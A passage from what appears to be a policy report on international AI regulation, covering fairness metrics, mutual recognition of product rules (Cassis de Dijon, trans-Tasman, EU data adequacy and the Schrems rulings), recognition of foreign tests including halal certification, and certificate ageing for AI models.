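| Qualified southerners left out | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Unqualified northerners interviewed | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Unqualified southerners interviewed | 0 of 70 | 15 of 70 |
| Equalised odds? | Yes | No |
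| Disparate impact ratio | 0.5 | 1 |

Better software would not remove the conflict, since the first shortlist contains no mistakes. Suppose the software selects a share *t* of qualified applicants and a share *f* of unqualified ones. Equalised odds requires *t* and *f* to be the same in both regions. The software then selects 60*t* + 40*f* northerners and 30*t* + 70*f* southerners. These numbers are equal only if *t* = *f*, so that being qualified makes no difference to an applicant's chances. The employer could satisfy both measures by drawing lots, but not by using software that can tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

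A government that wants employers to judge applicants only by their qualifications would choose equalised odds. One that believes southerners have fewer qualifications because the state neglected their schools might choose the other measure, so that employers help make up for it. The choice is politically contested in the United States, where President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop relying on disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows.

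A reporting standard can reduce the problem by requiring the counts in the table instead of a single score. Each regulator could then calculate the measure its law prescribes. Such a standard would also be harder to abuse. Wasi and colleagues ask for at least one overall measure and one that compares groups, but they leave the developer some choice, so a company with the first shortlist could report perfect equalised odds and omit the ratio of 0.5.

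Even the counts depend on who is considered qualified and which groups are compared. Past performance reviews, if used to judge who is qualified, may reflect the prejudice that the test is supposed to detect. Comparing racial groups requires data that an American employer may keep but that French law makes very difficult for an employer in Paris to collect. A standard that required racial data would therefore create a new conflict between national rules.

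Standards bodies could let each country choose the groups and define "qualified", and require developers to state these choices next to the counts. The results would be harder to compare across borders, but readers could see why they differed. Governments would have to agree that both measures are worth showing, which is a much smaller concession than agreeing on which one an employer must satisfy.

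## Accepting products made under foreign rules

Governments that cannot agree on a common standard can keep their own rules and still admit products made under another country's. European and Australasian governments have done this for decades with goods such as food and furniture. The nearest precedent for rules about values is the EU's practice of judging whether foreign countries protect personal data adequately. EU judges have twice struck down its decisions about the United States.

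### Recognition and equivalence

Mutual recognition of rules lets a company sell a product in every participating country if it is lawful in one of them. Under equivalence, the importing country must find that the foreign rule achieves the level of protection that country requires.

Suppose one country requires children's night lights to survive a fall of one metre, and its neighbour requires plastic housings at least two millimetres thick. If the two have agreed on mutual recognition, the first country admits the neighbour's lights without drop-testing them. Under equivalence, it would first test some of them and admit the lights only if enough survived. If the neighbour later reduced its minimum thickness to one millimetre, mutual recognition would normally cover the thinner lights too, but the first country would have to reassess a finding of equivalence.

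Recognition changes who has to act, because a recognised product may enter unless the importing country justifies refusing it. Without recognition, the product stays out until that country is satisfied with the foreign rule.

Under the SPS Agreement, a country must accept a foreign food rule that differs from its own if the exporting country objectively demonstrates that the rule achieves the importer's level of protection. For other goods, the TBT Agreement requires only that countries give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign rules as equivalent. For services, the GATS lets a country recognise the licences of some foreign suppliers and not others, but the country must give other members an adequate opportunity to show that their licences deserve the same treatment. If the EU recognised Korean licences for chatbot services, for example, it would also have to let Brazil argue for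 recognition of its own.

### A French liqueur in Germany

Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur, contained 15 to 20% alcohol. German law required at least 25% in fruit liqueurs, so the German spirits authority told the retailer Rewe that it could not sell the liqueur in Germany. Rewe sued, and a German court asked the European Court of Justice whether the minimum violated the European treaty's ban on import restrictions.

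Germany defended its minimum alcohol content partly on health grounds, claiming that weak drinks build up a tolerance to alcohol more easily than strong ones. In *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), the European Court of Justice dismissed this argument because Germans could already buy many weak drinks and usually diluted the strong ones. Germany also argued that weaker liqueurs had an unfair advantage, since high taxes made alcohol the most expensive ingredient, and that the lowest limit in any member state would become the limit for all. The Court replied that labels stating a drink's origin and strength would keep sales fair. It concluded that there was no valid reason to keep out alcoholic drinks lawfully produced and sold in another member state.

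The ruling still lets a country apply its own rule to imports when there are no common European rules and the national rule is necessary to satisfy "mandatory requirements", a term for important public interests. The Court mentioned in particular effective tax supervision, public health, fair commercial transactions and consumer protection, and later added others, such as protecting the environment. The treaty itself also allows restrictions for reasons such as public morality.

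### How EU countries handle refusals today

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/515* (2019) turns the principle into a procedure for goods, or aspects of goods, that common European rules do not cover. Suppose a Portuguese company sells bookcases in France, and a French authority doubts that they meet French rules:

1. The company may sign a declaration that it lawfully sells the bookcases in Portugal. With supporting evidence, the authority must accept this as sufficient proof.
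2. The authority tells the company which French rule is at issue and gives it at least 15 working days to respond. The bookcases normally stay on sale in the meantime.
3. If the authority refuses them, it must state the public interest it is protecting, the evidence it considered and why the refusal goes no further than necessary. It cannot refuse a bookcase merely for achieving the aim of the French rule in a different way.
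4. The company can challenge the decision in court or turn to SOLVIT, a free problem-solving network of national administrations. A SOLVIT centre can ask the European Commission for an opinion, which is due within 45 working days.

The procedure thus combines recognition with something close to an equivalence test, but the authority has to carry out the test and justify the result.

The regulation is more lenient towards refusals based on values. An authority may suspend sales during its assessment if the product poses a serious risk to health, safety or the environment, or if the country generally prohibits such products on grounds of public morality or public security. The authority must give the Commission a technical or scientific justification for a suspension based on risk, but not for one based on morality. The regulation also does not cover certain decisions by law enforcement authorities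 about racist offences and the symbols of unconstitutional organisations.

The EU adopted these rules because its 2008 regulation had failed. By the EU's own account, companies barely knew of or used the information offices that regulation created, and authorities rarely reported refusals as required. According to the law firm Eubelius' *New Regulation on the marketing of products in the EU*, many companies simply adjusted their products to each country's rules, and authorities often turned away companies that invoked recognition. The employers' federation BusinessEurope still asks for more guidance and enforcement under the 2019 procedure in its position paper *Free Movement of Goods* (2025). As a lobby group, BusinessEurope has an interest in easier market access, but the EU judged the earlier regulation just as harshly. If recognition works this unevenly among countries with a common court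 and legislature, it is unlikely to work between China and the United States without active administration.

### When an imported product offends a value

In the 1990s the German city of Bonn banned a game in which players fired laser guns at one another, because it considered simulated killing an affront to human dignity. The operator, Omega, used equipment from a British company, and such games were lawful in Britain. In 2004 the European Court of Justice upheld the ban, ruling that Germany did not have to show that other member states shared its conception of dignity.

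In the second case, a company called Avides Media imported Japanese cartoons on DVD and video from Britain, where the film classification board had rated them suitable for viewers aged 15 and over. German law prohibited mail-order sales of films that a German body had not rated. In 2008 the Court accepted this ban too, although the British board had already checked the cartoons for a similar purpose. Germany only had to make its rating procedure accessible and reasonably quick, and let companies challenge a refusal in court.

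A country that wanted to rate children's chatbots itself could make much the same argument. Even in the world's most developed system of recognition, a government can often keep its own rule when the dispute is about what people may see or do rather than a drink's alcohol content.

### Australia and New Zealand

Australia and New Zealand agreed on broad mutual recognition in 1996, and the Trans-Tasman Mutual Recognition Arrangement took effect in 1998. According to FoodLegal's *Trans-Tasman Mutual Recognition Act 1997*, the Australian act's main principle is that goods that can lawfully be sold in New Zealand can also be sold in Australia without meeting certain Australian requirements. The arrangement also lets people in licensed occupations register in the other country.

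The act, in the version that the Federal Register of Legislation (2019) publishes, has several ways to keep a law outside the arrangement:

- Exclusions cover customs controls, intellectual property, taxation and some international obligations.
- Permanent exemptions cover laws on matters such as quarantine and endangered species. Adding one normally requires the agreement of every participating government.
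- Temporary exemptions let one government act alone for up to 12 months, but only to protect health and safety or to limit pollution. With the support of two thirds of the governments, an exemption can last up to 12 months longer while they carry out an agreed solution.
- Special exemptions, which governments must renew at least every 12 months, cover goods on which they still hope to cooperate.

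A government that objected to an imported product purely on moral grounds could not use a temporary exemption. It would have to persuade all the other governments to add a permanent one. The permanent exemptions have included indecent material and gaming machines from the outset, because the two countries preferred to make their own decisions about pornography and gambling despite their unusually similar laws and cultures.

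The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent research and advisory body, has reviewed the arrangement several times. Its *Review of mutual recognition (2003)* finds signs that the arrangement has been effective, although data are limited. Its *Review of mutual recognition schemes (2009)* is more confident that goods and workers have become more mobile, but also finds that regulators often neglect their obligations and companies don't make full use of their rights. According to the draft of the next review, *Mutual Recognition Schemes* (2015), the arrangement covered about 85% of trade in goods between the two countries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the trade would have happened without it.

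In 2015 no product was under a temporary or special exemption, but the number of permanent exemptions had grown. Medicines and medical devices had a special exemption while the two countries planned a joint regulator, but the countries abandoned the plan in 2014 and the exemption became permanent. The Productivity Commission's final report, *Mutual recognition schemes* (2015), concludes that the arrangement generally works well but that exemptions, weak oversight and uncooperative regulators could gradually reduce its benefits. The committee of officials in charge had almost stopped functioning.

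Officials resisted recognition most openly where they felt morally responsible for the result. The law barred them from requiring new background checks for people who registered through mutual recognition. According to the Productivity Commission, authorities that register teachers and nurses openly ignored this restriction because the public would blame them if someone harmed a child. The reviewers sided with these authorities and proposed letting the checks continue. An official who had to allow a foreign chatbot into schools might well react the same way.

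### Judging how another country protects personal data

EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU and three neighbours. The European Commission can lift the restriction for a country with an adequacy decision, a form of equivalence in which it finds that the country protects personal data well enough. The Commission examines the country's law, how authorities enforce it and when the state can read the data, and it reviews its finding at least every four years.

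The EU's adequacy decisions allow personal data to be sent to countries whose protections are essentially equivalent to its own. They are a closer precedent for AI value rules than the Cassis de Dijon ruling on liqueur, because the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right and the harm when an intelligence agency reads someone's messages is hard to measure.

The United States has no general federal privacy law for companies. In 2000 the European Commission therefore approved Safe Harbour, under which American companies promised to follow a set of privacy principles. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the extent of American surveillance. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then asked the Irish data protection authority to stop Facebook's European subsidiary from sending his data to the United States. The authority refused because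 the Commission had already found Safe Harbour adequate.

Schrems went to court, and in October 2015 the European Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour in the ruling known as Schrems I. The Court interpreted "adequate" to mean "essentially equivalent". A foreign country may protect data by different means, but the protection has to be about as good in practice. The Commission had not established that US protection met this standard. The Court also held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications violates the essence of the right to privacy. National authorities must examine complaints even where an adequacy decision exists, although only the Court can declare the decision invalid.

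Its replacement, Privacy Shield, followed in 2016 and added American assurances about surveillance and an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints from Europeans. In July 2020 the Court struck it down as well, in Schrems II. It found that American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not sufficiently independent and could not give binding orders to intelligence agencies.

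Neither ruling stopped data transfers for long. Many companies relied on standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to protect the data. The Court left these clauses in place, but exporters must check whether the recipient's national law allows it to keep that promise. Relying on the clauses was still risky, and in 2023 the Irish authority fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for transfers made under them.

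In 2022 President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to collect data only where necessary and proportionate, and set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints. The Commission approved the current arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, on 10 July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the decision, arguing that the new review court was not independent and that American agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, upheld the decision on 3 September 2025 (Wery, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*, 2025).

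Latombe has appealed to the Court of Justice, which had not ruled as of 19 November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The framework therefore remains in force, with more than 3,700 participating organisations. It faces a newer problem because the US Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, upheld the dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioner without cause. The FTC enforces the companies' promises, and the EU's approval refers explicitly to limits on the president's power to dismiss its commissioners. In July, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, asked the European Commission to review the framework. Schrems was drafting another complaint in August.

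American and European officials told a privacy conference in November that the ruling did not threaten the framework. Alex Greenstein of the US Commerce Department pointed out that the FTC can still enforce companies' commitments and complaints pass through several other stages first. Both speakers help run the framework, so their confidence is unsurprising, but no court has contradicted them so far.

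The dispute over the FTC shows that a finding of equivalence can depend on a country's regulators as well as its rules. European regulators did not need a change in American privacy rules to doubt the protection, because the EU had also relied on the FTC's independence. If the EU ever judged foreign AI laws this way, it would have to watch the regulators who enforce them as closely as the laws themselves.

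Adequacy decisions for other countries have been more stable. Switzerland has had one since 2000, and the Commission reaffirmed it in 2024. Japan obtained one in 2019 after agreeing to apply stricter rules to data from Europe than to other data. Japanese companies therefore have to treat two groups of people differently, but Japan did not have to rewrite its whole privacy law.

### Certifying companies instead of countries

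Under the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, approved certifiers assess individual companies rather than a country's whole legal system. The rules grew out of a system that Asia-Pacific economies launched in 2011, and members include the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. A company applies to a certifier, known as an accountability agent, which checks its privacy practices against a common list of requirements. The certifier also handles complaints, and a government authority in the company's home country can enforce its commitments.

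A certificate does not exempt the company from any national privacy law. Each member decides what legal effect the certificate has. Japan and Singapore, for example, accept it as a basis for sending personal data to a certified company abroad. Governments with very different laws can join because they do not have to declare one another's laws adequate.

The weakness of this approach is that a company cannot make promises on behalf of its government. A certified American cloud provider may have strong security and handle complaints promptly, yet still have to hand over data to an intelligence agency. That kind of access was central to both Schrems rulings. When the Commission approved data transfers to Japan, it concluded that the Asia-Pacific system offered clearly weaker protection, so a Japanese company cannot rely on a recipient's certificate alone when it passes European data on to another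 country.

For AI, company certification could show that a developer keeps records and responds to complaints. Certification would be less convincing if the importing country feared that the developer's government could order changes to the model's answers.

### Where recognition lasted

Recognition lasted longest, and caused least trouble, where four conditions held:

- Similar aims. The Productivity Commission's draft notes that the Australian and New Zealand governments accepted from the start that they sought similar outcomes. The EU and the United States also agreed on much of what companies should do with personal data, but not on what intelligence agencies could do with it.
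- Trust in the other country's enforcement. A teacher's clean record in one place reassures officials in another only if they trust whoever checked it.
- A court or committee that settles refusals. Rewe could force Germany to justify its rule. The trans-Tasman arrangement relied more on committees of ministers and officials, and suffered when one of these stopped functioning.
- A way out. A government is more willing to accept foreign rules if it can react when something goes wrong. The trans-Tasman time limits keep a quick reaction from turning into a permanent barrier by default.

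These lessons come from a handful of cases, and nobody can vary one condition while holding the others constant. Courts can also block recognition. The European Court of Justice made a reluctant government accept a foreign product in *Cassis de Dijon*, but in the Schrems cases it stopped the Commission from accepting foreign data protection that fell short of European rights. A government that promises to recognise foreign AI rules may therefore find that its constitution or judges prevent it from keeping the promise.

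### Recognition and the three kinds of difference

Recognition can waive a duty that the importing country's value rule imposes but the home country lacks. Under the EU's regulation, a product counts as lawfully marketed even if its home country has no rule on the matter. Suppose one country requires a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine, and its neighbour doesn't. Under full recognition, the neighbour's chatbots could enter without the disclosure, and users would lose a protection that the developer could provide in one sentence. Keeping the duty is more sensible. Under equivalence, the developer could omit the disclosure only if its chatbot made the same fact clear in some other way, such as a permanent robot symbol on the screen.

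Equivalence handles different thresholds better than mutual recognition does. Suppose an importing country allows a chatbot at most 30 discriminatory answers per 1,000. The exporting country allows 50 before the sale, but its regulator then makes developers find and correct half of the remaining faults. That reduces the number to 25, so the importing country could accept the foreign rule as equivalent. Without the later corrections, it would have to refuse equivalence, whereas mutual recognition would oblige it to tolerate 20 more discriminatory answers per 1,000 than its own rule allows. This assumes that both countries would mark the same answers as discriminatory.

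Recognition does not work when one country requires what another forbids. If China recognised American rules for chatbots, a developer could lawfully offer Chinese users a model that answered questions about June 1989. China's ban on such answers would then have little point, because anyone in the country could get them from an imported chatbot. Domestic developers would still have to refuse, and would soon object to the unequal treatment. If the United States recognised Chinese rules, an American agency would have to buy a model that withheld the answer, contrary to its own truth-seeking principle.

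Equivalence does not work here either, because a rule that requires an answer cannot achieve the aim of a rule that forbids it. A label worked for the liqueur because a German shopper who read "17% alcohol" could choose another bottle, which satisfied Germany's concern about fair sales. A label reading "This chatbot follows American rules" would inform Chinese users, but it would not satisfy the Chinese government, which objects to the answer itself.

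Accepting products made under foreign rules depends on both countries' rules having similar aims, and American and Chinese value rules for AI do not. More trust in each other's inspectors would not make up for this, because even an honest American inspector would confirm that the model gives the answer China prohibits.

### Recognition limited to agreed subjects

Defenders of recognition can reply that countries can limit what they accept. The EU's adequacy decision for Canada covers only data that goes to organisations subject to Canada's federal privacy law for businesses. The EU also applies recognition to separate aspects of a product, so a common European rule may govern one aspect of a machine while recognition covers another.

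Some AI rules are promising subjects for such an agreement. The EU and South Korea, for instance, both want people to know when they are dealing with AI. Each could accept notices that follow the other's rules on wording and placement, and the agreement could leave out discrimination and political content. Faveri and colleagues propose agreements that would let the results of an AI audit in one country be used in another, which is a smaller concession than accepting foreign rules.

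Close partners could copy the trans-Tasman method, in which recognition covers everything the governments do not exempt. China and the United States would be wiser to list only the few subjects they accept. A short list would save developers less money, but neither government would accidentally promise to admit answers it forbids.

A chatbot that satisfies every rule on even a careful list of recognised rules still cannot enter a market if it breaks a rule the agreement leaves out. If that rule concerns history, the developer may retrain the model to change its answers on the subject, and the training may also affect how it treats ethnic groups or how often it refuses harmless questions. A manufacturer can change the plug on a toaster without changing how it browns bread, but AI developers can't always isolate a change. After each substantial change, the importing country could reasonably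 ask for new evidence that the model still meets the recognised rules, and the agreement would need to specify who provides it.

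## Accepting foreign tests while keeping national rules

A government that rejects another country's rule may still accept test results from that country's laboratories. Under mutual recognition of tests, an American laboratory checks a radio against European limits, and the European Union relies on the result. In 1998, the United States and the EU agreed to try this in six sectors, with mixed success. Indonesia does something similar with a religious requirement.

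### How a foreign test gets a product into a market

The procedure in the European Community and United States' *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) has five steps. Suppose country A exports radios to country B:

1. Designation: an authority in A chooses a laboratory that can test against B's rules, and audits it regularly.
2. Acceptance: A proposes the laboratory to B, which has 60 days to confirm or oppose it. B can keep it off the list with documented evidence that it is incompetent or breaks the requirements, and can ask for 30 more days to check that evidence.
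3. Testing: the laboratory tests the radio against B's limits, not A's.
4. Admission: B accepts the result, so the radio can go on sale without a second test.
5. Challenge: B can still ban or recall a radio that is dangerous or breaks its rules, but must give A its reasons within 15 days. It can also challenge the laboratory itself.

A joint committee, in which each side has one vote, decides unanimously whether to suspend a laboratory. If it can't agree within 10 days, the side that challenged the laboratory gets the suspension it asked for. Results from before the suspension normally remain valid.

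The agreement states explicitly that neither side has to accept the other's technical regulations. B can tighten its limits, normally with 60 days' notice, and the laboratory in A then has to test against the new limits. This makes the method attractive for value rules, because B never has to declare that A's values are as good as its own.

### What happened in the six sectors

| Sector | Result |
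|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | In use |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices disturb one another) | In use |
| Recreational boats | In use |
| Electrical safety | Stalled, and the EU suspended it |
| Medical devices | Never came into use |
| Inspections of drug factories | Stalled, then restarted in 2017 |

USTR's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* records that the two sides went on to list laboratories in telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility. Radio interference suits this method because instruments can measure it and a mistaken result is rarely fatal.

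The electrical safety part of the agreement stalled over who could approve a laboratory. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires much of the electrical equipment in American workplaces to be approved by a laboratory it has recognised. It insisted on putting European laboratories through its own recognition process, although the agreement was meant to let European governments designate them.

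The medical devices annex covered inspections of manufacturers' quality systems and some evaluations of products, according to the Federal Register (1998). Both sides were supposed to build confidence in each other's assessors during a three-year transition that began in December 1998. A progress report by the FDA, the American drug and device regulator, and its partners covers a fourth year of this work. In *Third Party Inspections*, a page archived in 2004, the FDA still expected the annex to start once each side could list enough assessors.

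Recognition of drug inspections stalled in much the same way. The FDA had to judge whether European inspectorates were equivalent to its own, and the transition period ended before it had done so. A 2012 American law allowed the FDA to rely on foreign inspectorates it found capable, and from 2014 FDA staff watched European inspectorates audit one another. A revised annex took effect in November 2017. The FDA first recognized the inspectorates of eight EU countries and gradually added the rest, finishing in July 2019.

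The US and the EU had always wanted clean drug factories. The main change was that the FDA got to know the European inspectors, and it could start with the countries whose inspectors it trusted instead of waiting until it trusted all 28. AI regulators could copy this gradual approach.

### Swiss medical devices

Recognition can also fail when nobody doubts the tests. Under an agreement in force since 2002, Switzerland and the EU accept each other's product assessments in about twenty sectors, but they have to update the agreement when their laws change. A stricter EU law on medical devices took effect on 26 May 2021, and Switzerland had rewritten its own law to match. The same day, the Swiss government broke off seven years of talks with the EU about a wider treaty. The EU had made the update for medical devices depend on those talks, so recognition lapsed for those products.

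Swiss manufacturers suddenly needed new labels and a representative inside the EU. Their trade association estimated the cost at 114 million Swiss francs initially and 75 million a year after that. Switzerland kept admitting devices with European certificates because its hospitals needed them, so the smaller partner bore much of the cost.

The transatlantic agreement limits the grounds on which either side can suspend an annex, and an unrelated political dispute is not one of them. This limit would not have helped the Swiss, because the EU only had to refuse to update the agreement while the law changed. An agreement on AI tests would need updating much more often, which would give the stronger partner more opportunities to apply pressure.

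### Halal certificates from abroad

Indonesia's halal law of 2014 is the closest precedent for an AI value rule. It is phasing in mandatory certification that food, drink, cosmetics and many other goods comply with Islamic law. Importers may still bring in pork and alcohol, but these must carry a clear non-halal label.

*Complying with Indonesian halal requirements*, a guide from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), explains how Indonesia accepts foreign halal certificates. Indonesia's halal agency, BPJPH, approves foreign certifiers for particular kinds of product. An Australian food company gets its certificate from an approved certifier and must keep halal goods separate from other goods during production, storage and transport. The Indonesian importer registers the certificate online for 800,000 rupiah, about 65 Australian dollars.

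By September 2026, BPJPH, Indonesia's halal agency, had approved 14 Australian certifiers, though not all for the same work. The Islamic Co-ordinating Council of Victoria, for example, can certify slaughtering, while Halal Australia can certify only food and drinks. A company can also invite Indonesian auditors, but it has to pay for their flights and accommodation and wait until they are available.

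Indonesia's agency approves foreign halal certifiers directly, whereas under the transatlantic agreement the exporting government designates the certifiers. The Indonesian method is better suited to contested values because the Australian government does not have to choose who is fit to apply Islamic law. If the same method were used for AI, an American agency would not have to designate experts in China's core socialist values.

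Indonesia has partly separated knowing the value from believing in it. Its rules require a certified company to have a "halal supervisor" who is Muslim. DFAT reports that Indonesia has promised not to enforce the religious requirement in countries where Muslims are a minority, as long as the supervisor has a certificate from a training institution that BPJPH recommends. Indonesia has not yet put this promise into law. A government could likewise require chatbot testers to know its marking instructions without requiring them to share its politics.

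### Two postponements and a revoked inspection

Indonesia has had more trouble with its timetable. Imported food and drink originally needed halal certificates by October 2024, but the government moved the deadline to October 2026, according to Mondaq's *Foreign halal certificate registration in Indonesia*. RRI's *Indonesia Reaffirms Halal Certification by October 2026 at WTO Forum* (2026) reports that Indonesia confirmed the new date at a WTO meeting on trade concerns in March 2026. Antara News reported that the head of BPJPH also promised "there will be no delay". On 16 October 2026, two days before the deadline, the government postponed it to 18 October 2028.

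The government took into account the completion of mutual recognition agreements on halal certification when it set the new date for imports (Antara News, *RI extends halal certification mandate for select sectors to Oct. 2028*, 2026). It also cited advice from various associations (Khalisha, *Government extends some halal certification deadlines to 2028*, 2026). The Indonesian Ulema Council, the clerical body that managed halal certification until 2019, opposed the postponement (CNN Indonesia, *MUI Tak Setuju Wajib Halal Ditunda, Ini Alasannya*, 2026).

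Foreign governments have mostly objected to how Indonesia applies the requirement. In a 2020 statement to the TBT Committee, the United States recognised that Indonesian consumers need to know whether products are halal, and asked Indonesia to avoid unnecessary trade barriers. American trade officials later complained that Indonesia had repeatedly notified the WTO of halal measures only after they took effect, according to a report that APSN (2025) quotes.

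On 9 September 2026, Indonesia also began requiring each shipment of halal-certified products to be inspected in its country of origin, according to the German-Indonesian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. DFAT notes that the requirement included goods with a non-halal label, such as alcohol. Australia raised concerns, and Indonesia revoked it in October, in the same regulation that postponed the deadline.

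According to the WTO, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada told the TBT Committee in November that there had been progress on the halal law. The WTO's summary of the meeting does not describe the progress, but the countries probably meant the postponement and the end of the inspections. Indonesia has kept the religious requirement itself.

The United States obtained special terms in a February 2026 trade deal with Indonesia. The deal allows certain American certifiers to approve products without further Indonesian review and exempts American cosmetics and medical devices from halal certification, according to The Jakarta Post's *Halal provisions in US RI trade deal draw pushback* (2026). The exemption covers "any halal certification and halal labeling requirements", as quoted in VOI's *Government Emphasizes Not All American Products are Halal Certified*. BPJPH nevertheless maintained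 that the deal does not waive certification, according to RRI's *BPJPH Confirms That US Products in Indonesia Must Be Halal Certified* (2026).

Indonesia can accept American certificates and still keep its rule, provided the certifiers apply it properly. If it exempts American cosmetics instead, it drops the rule for one country's products, and French or Korean manufacturers could reasonably complain of discrimination.

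Halal rules are also easier to certify than many AI value rules. An auditor can trace the gelatine in a sweet back to a pig or a cow. Someone deciding whether a chatbot's answer harms the national image has much less evidence to work from. Even if a foreign laboratory followed Chinese marking instructions, Chinese officials would probably want to recheck the doubtful answers themselves.

### Foreign assessors under the AI Act

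Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows an assessment body in a non-EU country to do the work of a European one if the EU has an agreement with that country. The body must meet the act's requirements, such as those on independence and expertise, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. None of the six annexes to the EU's 1998 agreement with the United States covers AI as such, so an American laboratory would normally need a new annex first.

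Article 39 would help only companies that need an outside assessor. Ko explains that a biometric system needs one if its provider has not fully applied the relevant European standards or common specifications. AI in products such as lifts and medical devices goes through the existing assessment for that product, which may also involve an outside assessor. Like most stand-alone systems, the study-help chatbot would not need one in Europe, so Article 39 would not help its developer.

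### Crosswalks and joint tests

Even without a recognition agreement, countries can reduce repeated work by publishing a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework with those of another. In 2023, Singapore and the United States published one for AI Verify, Singapore's voluntary testing framework, and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For example, both frameworks expect developers to check their systems for unfair bias. A developer that has documented these checks for AI Verify can use the crosswalk to find where the same evidence belongs in the NIST framework.

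Singapore has also mapped AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001. But a crosswalk does not oblige any regulator to accept the evidence, and it can't fill the gap when one framework requires something the other omits. Mandatory rules often lack even a crosswalk. *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) warns of multiple, possibly incompatible certification frameworks with no mutual recognition agreements or official crosswalk.

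Government AI institutes have gone further and tested models together. In early 2025, members of what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes sent two openly available models thousands of harmful requests in ten languages, including Farsi, Malay, Swahili and Telugu. They wanted to see whether the models' safeguards worked outside English and whether testers in different countries could use the same method.

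The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in other languages, though this varied by language and type of harm. Literal translation was not enough. A request for someone's American Social Security number, for instance, is a poor privacy test in Malay unless the translator substitutes the Malaysian identity card number. The institutes used another language model to mark the answers, but human reviewers sometimes disagreed with it, and the reviewers also needed clearer instructions.

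A model that scores 95% in both English and Swahili may therefore have passed two tests of different difficulty. The institutes were testing for harms that most governments recognise, such as violent crime and breaches of privacy. A translator of value tests also has to decide which religious insult or political slogan in the new language is as offensive as the original.

No regulator has to accept the results of these exercises. The exercises could still help prepare for recognition, because they let institutes watch one another work, as the FDA watched European inspectors before relying on them.

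### What testers need to see

A tester can often check how a chatbot answers questions with the same access as any user, but some rules require more access. To check compliance with China's 90% requirement, the tester needs the unfiltered answers. To check whether training data represents the people a system will judge, a tester may need the data itself.

According to Ko, the AI Act gives outside assessors full access to the training, validation and test data when they assess a system's technical documentation, and lets them run their own tests if the provider's are inadequate. Ko points out that countries have not agreed on how much information an assessor may demand.

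Some trade agreements limit governments' access to source code, the instructions that programmers write. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, forbids governments from demanding source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for selling software. A regulator can still require a company to provide the code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination. It is debatable whether this exception covers a routine check of every product before sale. The source code clause in the CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries, protects only mass-market software and lets governments require changes to the code so that the software complies with their laws.

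It is unclear whether such clauses protect a model's parameters, which are set by training rather than written by programmers. The clauses hinder value rules less than it may seem, because testing a chatbot's answers does not require access to the code. They matter more for rules about how a developer builds its system.

Foreign testing could ease the conflict over secrecy. A laboratory in the developer's own country could examine confidential material and send only its findings abroad, so the developer would have fewer places to guard against leaks. But the importing country would have to rely on findings it could not fully check, so this works best where it already trusts the laboratory.

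### Why an AI certificate ages

A certificate describes the version the laboratory tested. Suppose a chatbot refuses 97% of forbidden questions in January. In March, its developer makes it less cautious because users complain about unnecessary refusals, and the rate falls to 93%. The January certificate is still genuine, but a country that requires 95% can no longer rely on it. If the developer updates the model every month and an assessment takes six weeks, each certificate is out of date by the time it arrives.

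The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Ko's examples are a change to the operating system or software architecture that could affect compliance, and a change to the system's intended purpose. These examples give less guidance on whether a small adjustment to training counts if it changes the system's answers on one sensitive subject but leaves its architecture and purpose alone.

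Drug regulators face a similar problem. They can't test every pill, so they inspect how the factory makes and checks them. An AI testing laboratory could assess how a developer approves updates, and have the developer repeat a fixed set of tests after each one. The model would need a full assessment only if its results changed by more than an agreed margin. The laboratory would have to keep some questions secret so that the developer couldn't train the model to pass them.

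Foreign tests are harder to accept when the questions are secret, because the importing country has to entrust those questions to a laboratory abroad. Both the rule and the model can change. China updates its question banks monthly, for example, so a foreign laboratory would need a steady supply of new questions and marking instructions.

### What five markets could save

Suppose five countries each charge 100 to assess the same chatbot. In each country, 60 pays for evidence that all five need, such as training records, security tests and a check of how the developer handles updates. The other 40 pays for testing the chatbot against that country's own values.

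| Arrangement | Calculation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate assessments | 5 × 100 | 500 |
| Three markets share evidence and two insist on their own | 60 + 2 × 60 + 5 × 40 | 380 |
| All five accept the same shared evidence | 60 + 5 × 40 | 260 |

If all five accept the shared evidence, the developer saves 240, or 48%, and every country still runs its full value test. With *n* markets, the cost falls from 100*n* to 60 + 40*n*. The saving is 30% with two markets and 57% with twenty, but it always stays below 60% because the national tests remain.

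The 60/40 split is invented, and governments would argue over it. For instance, a country that distrusts foreign security tests would move security testing into its national part. The calculation also assumes that the developer sells the same model everywhere. If the developer retrained the chatbot for one market, the laboratory would have to check how much of the shared evidence still applied to that version.

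## Selling a different version in each country

A national version is an AI product that its maker has adjusted to one country's value rules. Unlike recognition, this approach does not require any government to accept another's values, because each country gets a version that follows its own rules, just as toasters are sold with different plugs. Game publishers and websites have long done something similar in countries with conflicting values.

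### One questionnaire, many age ratings

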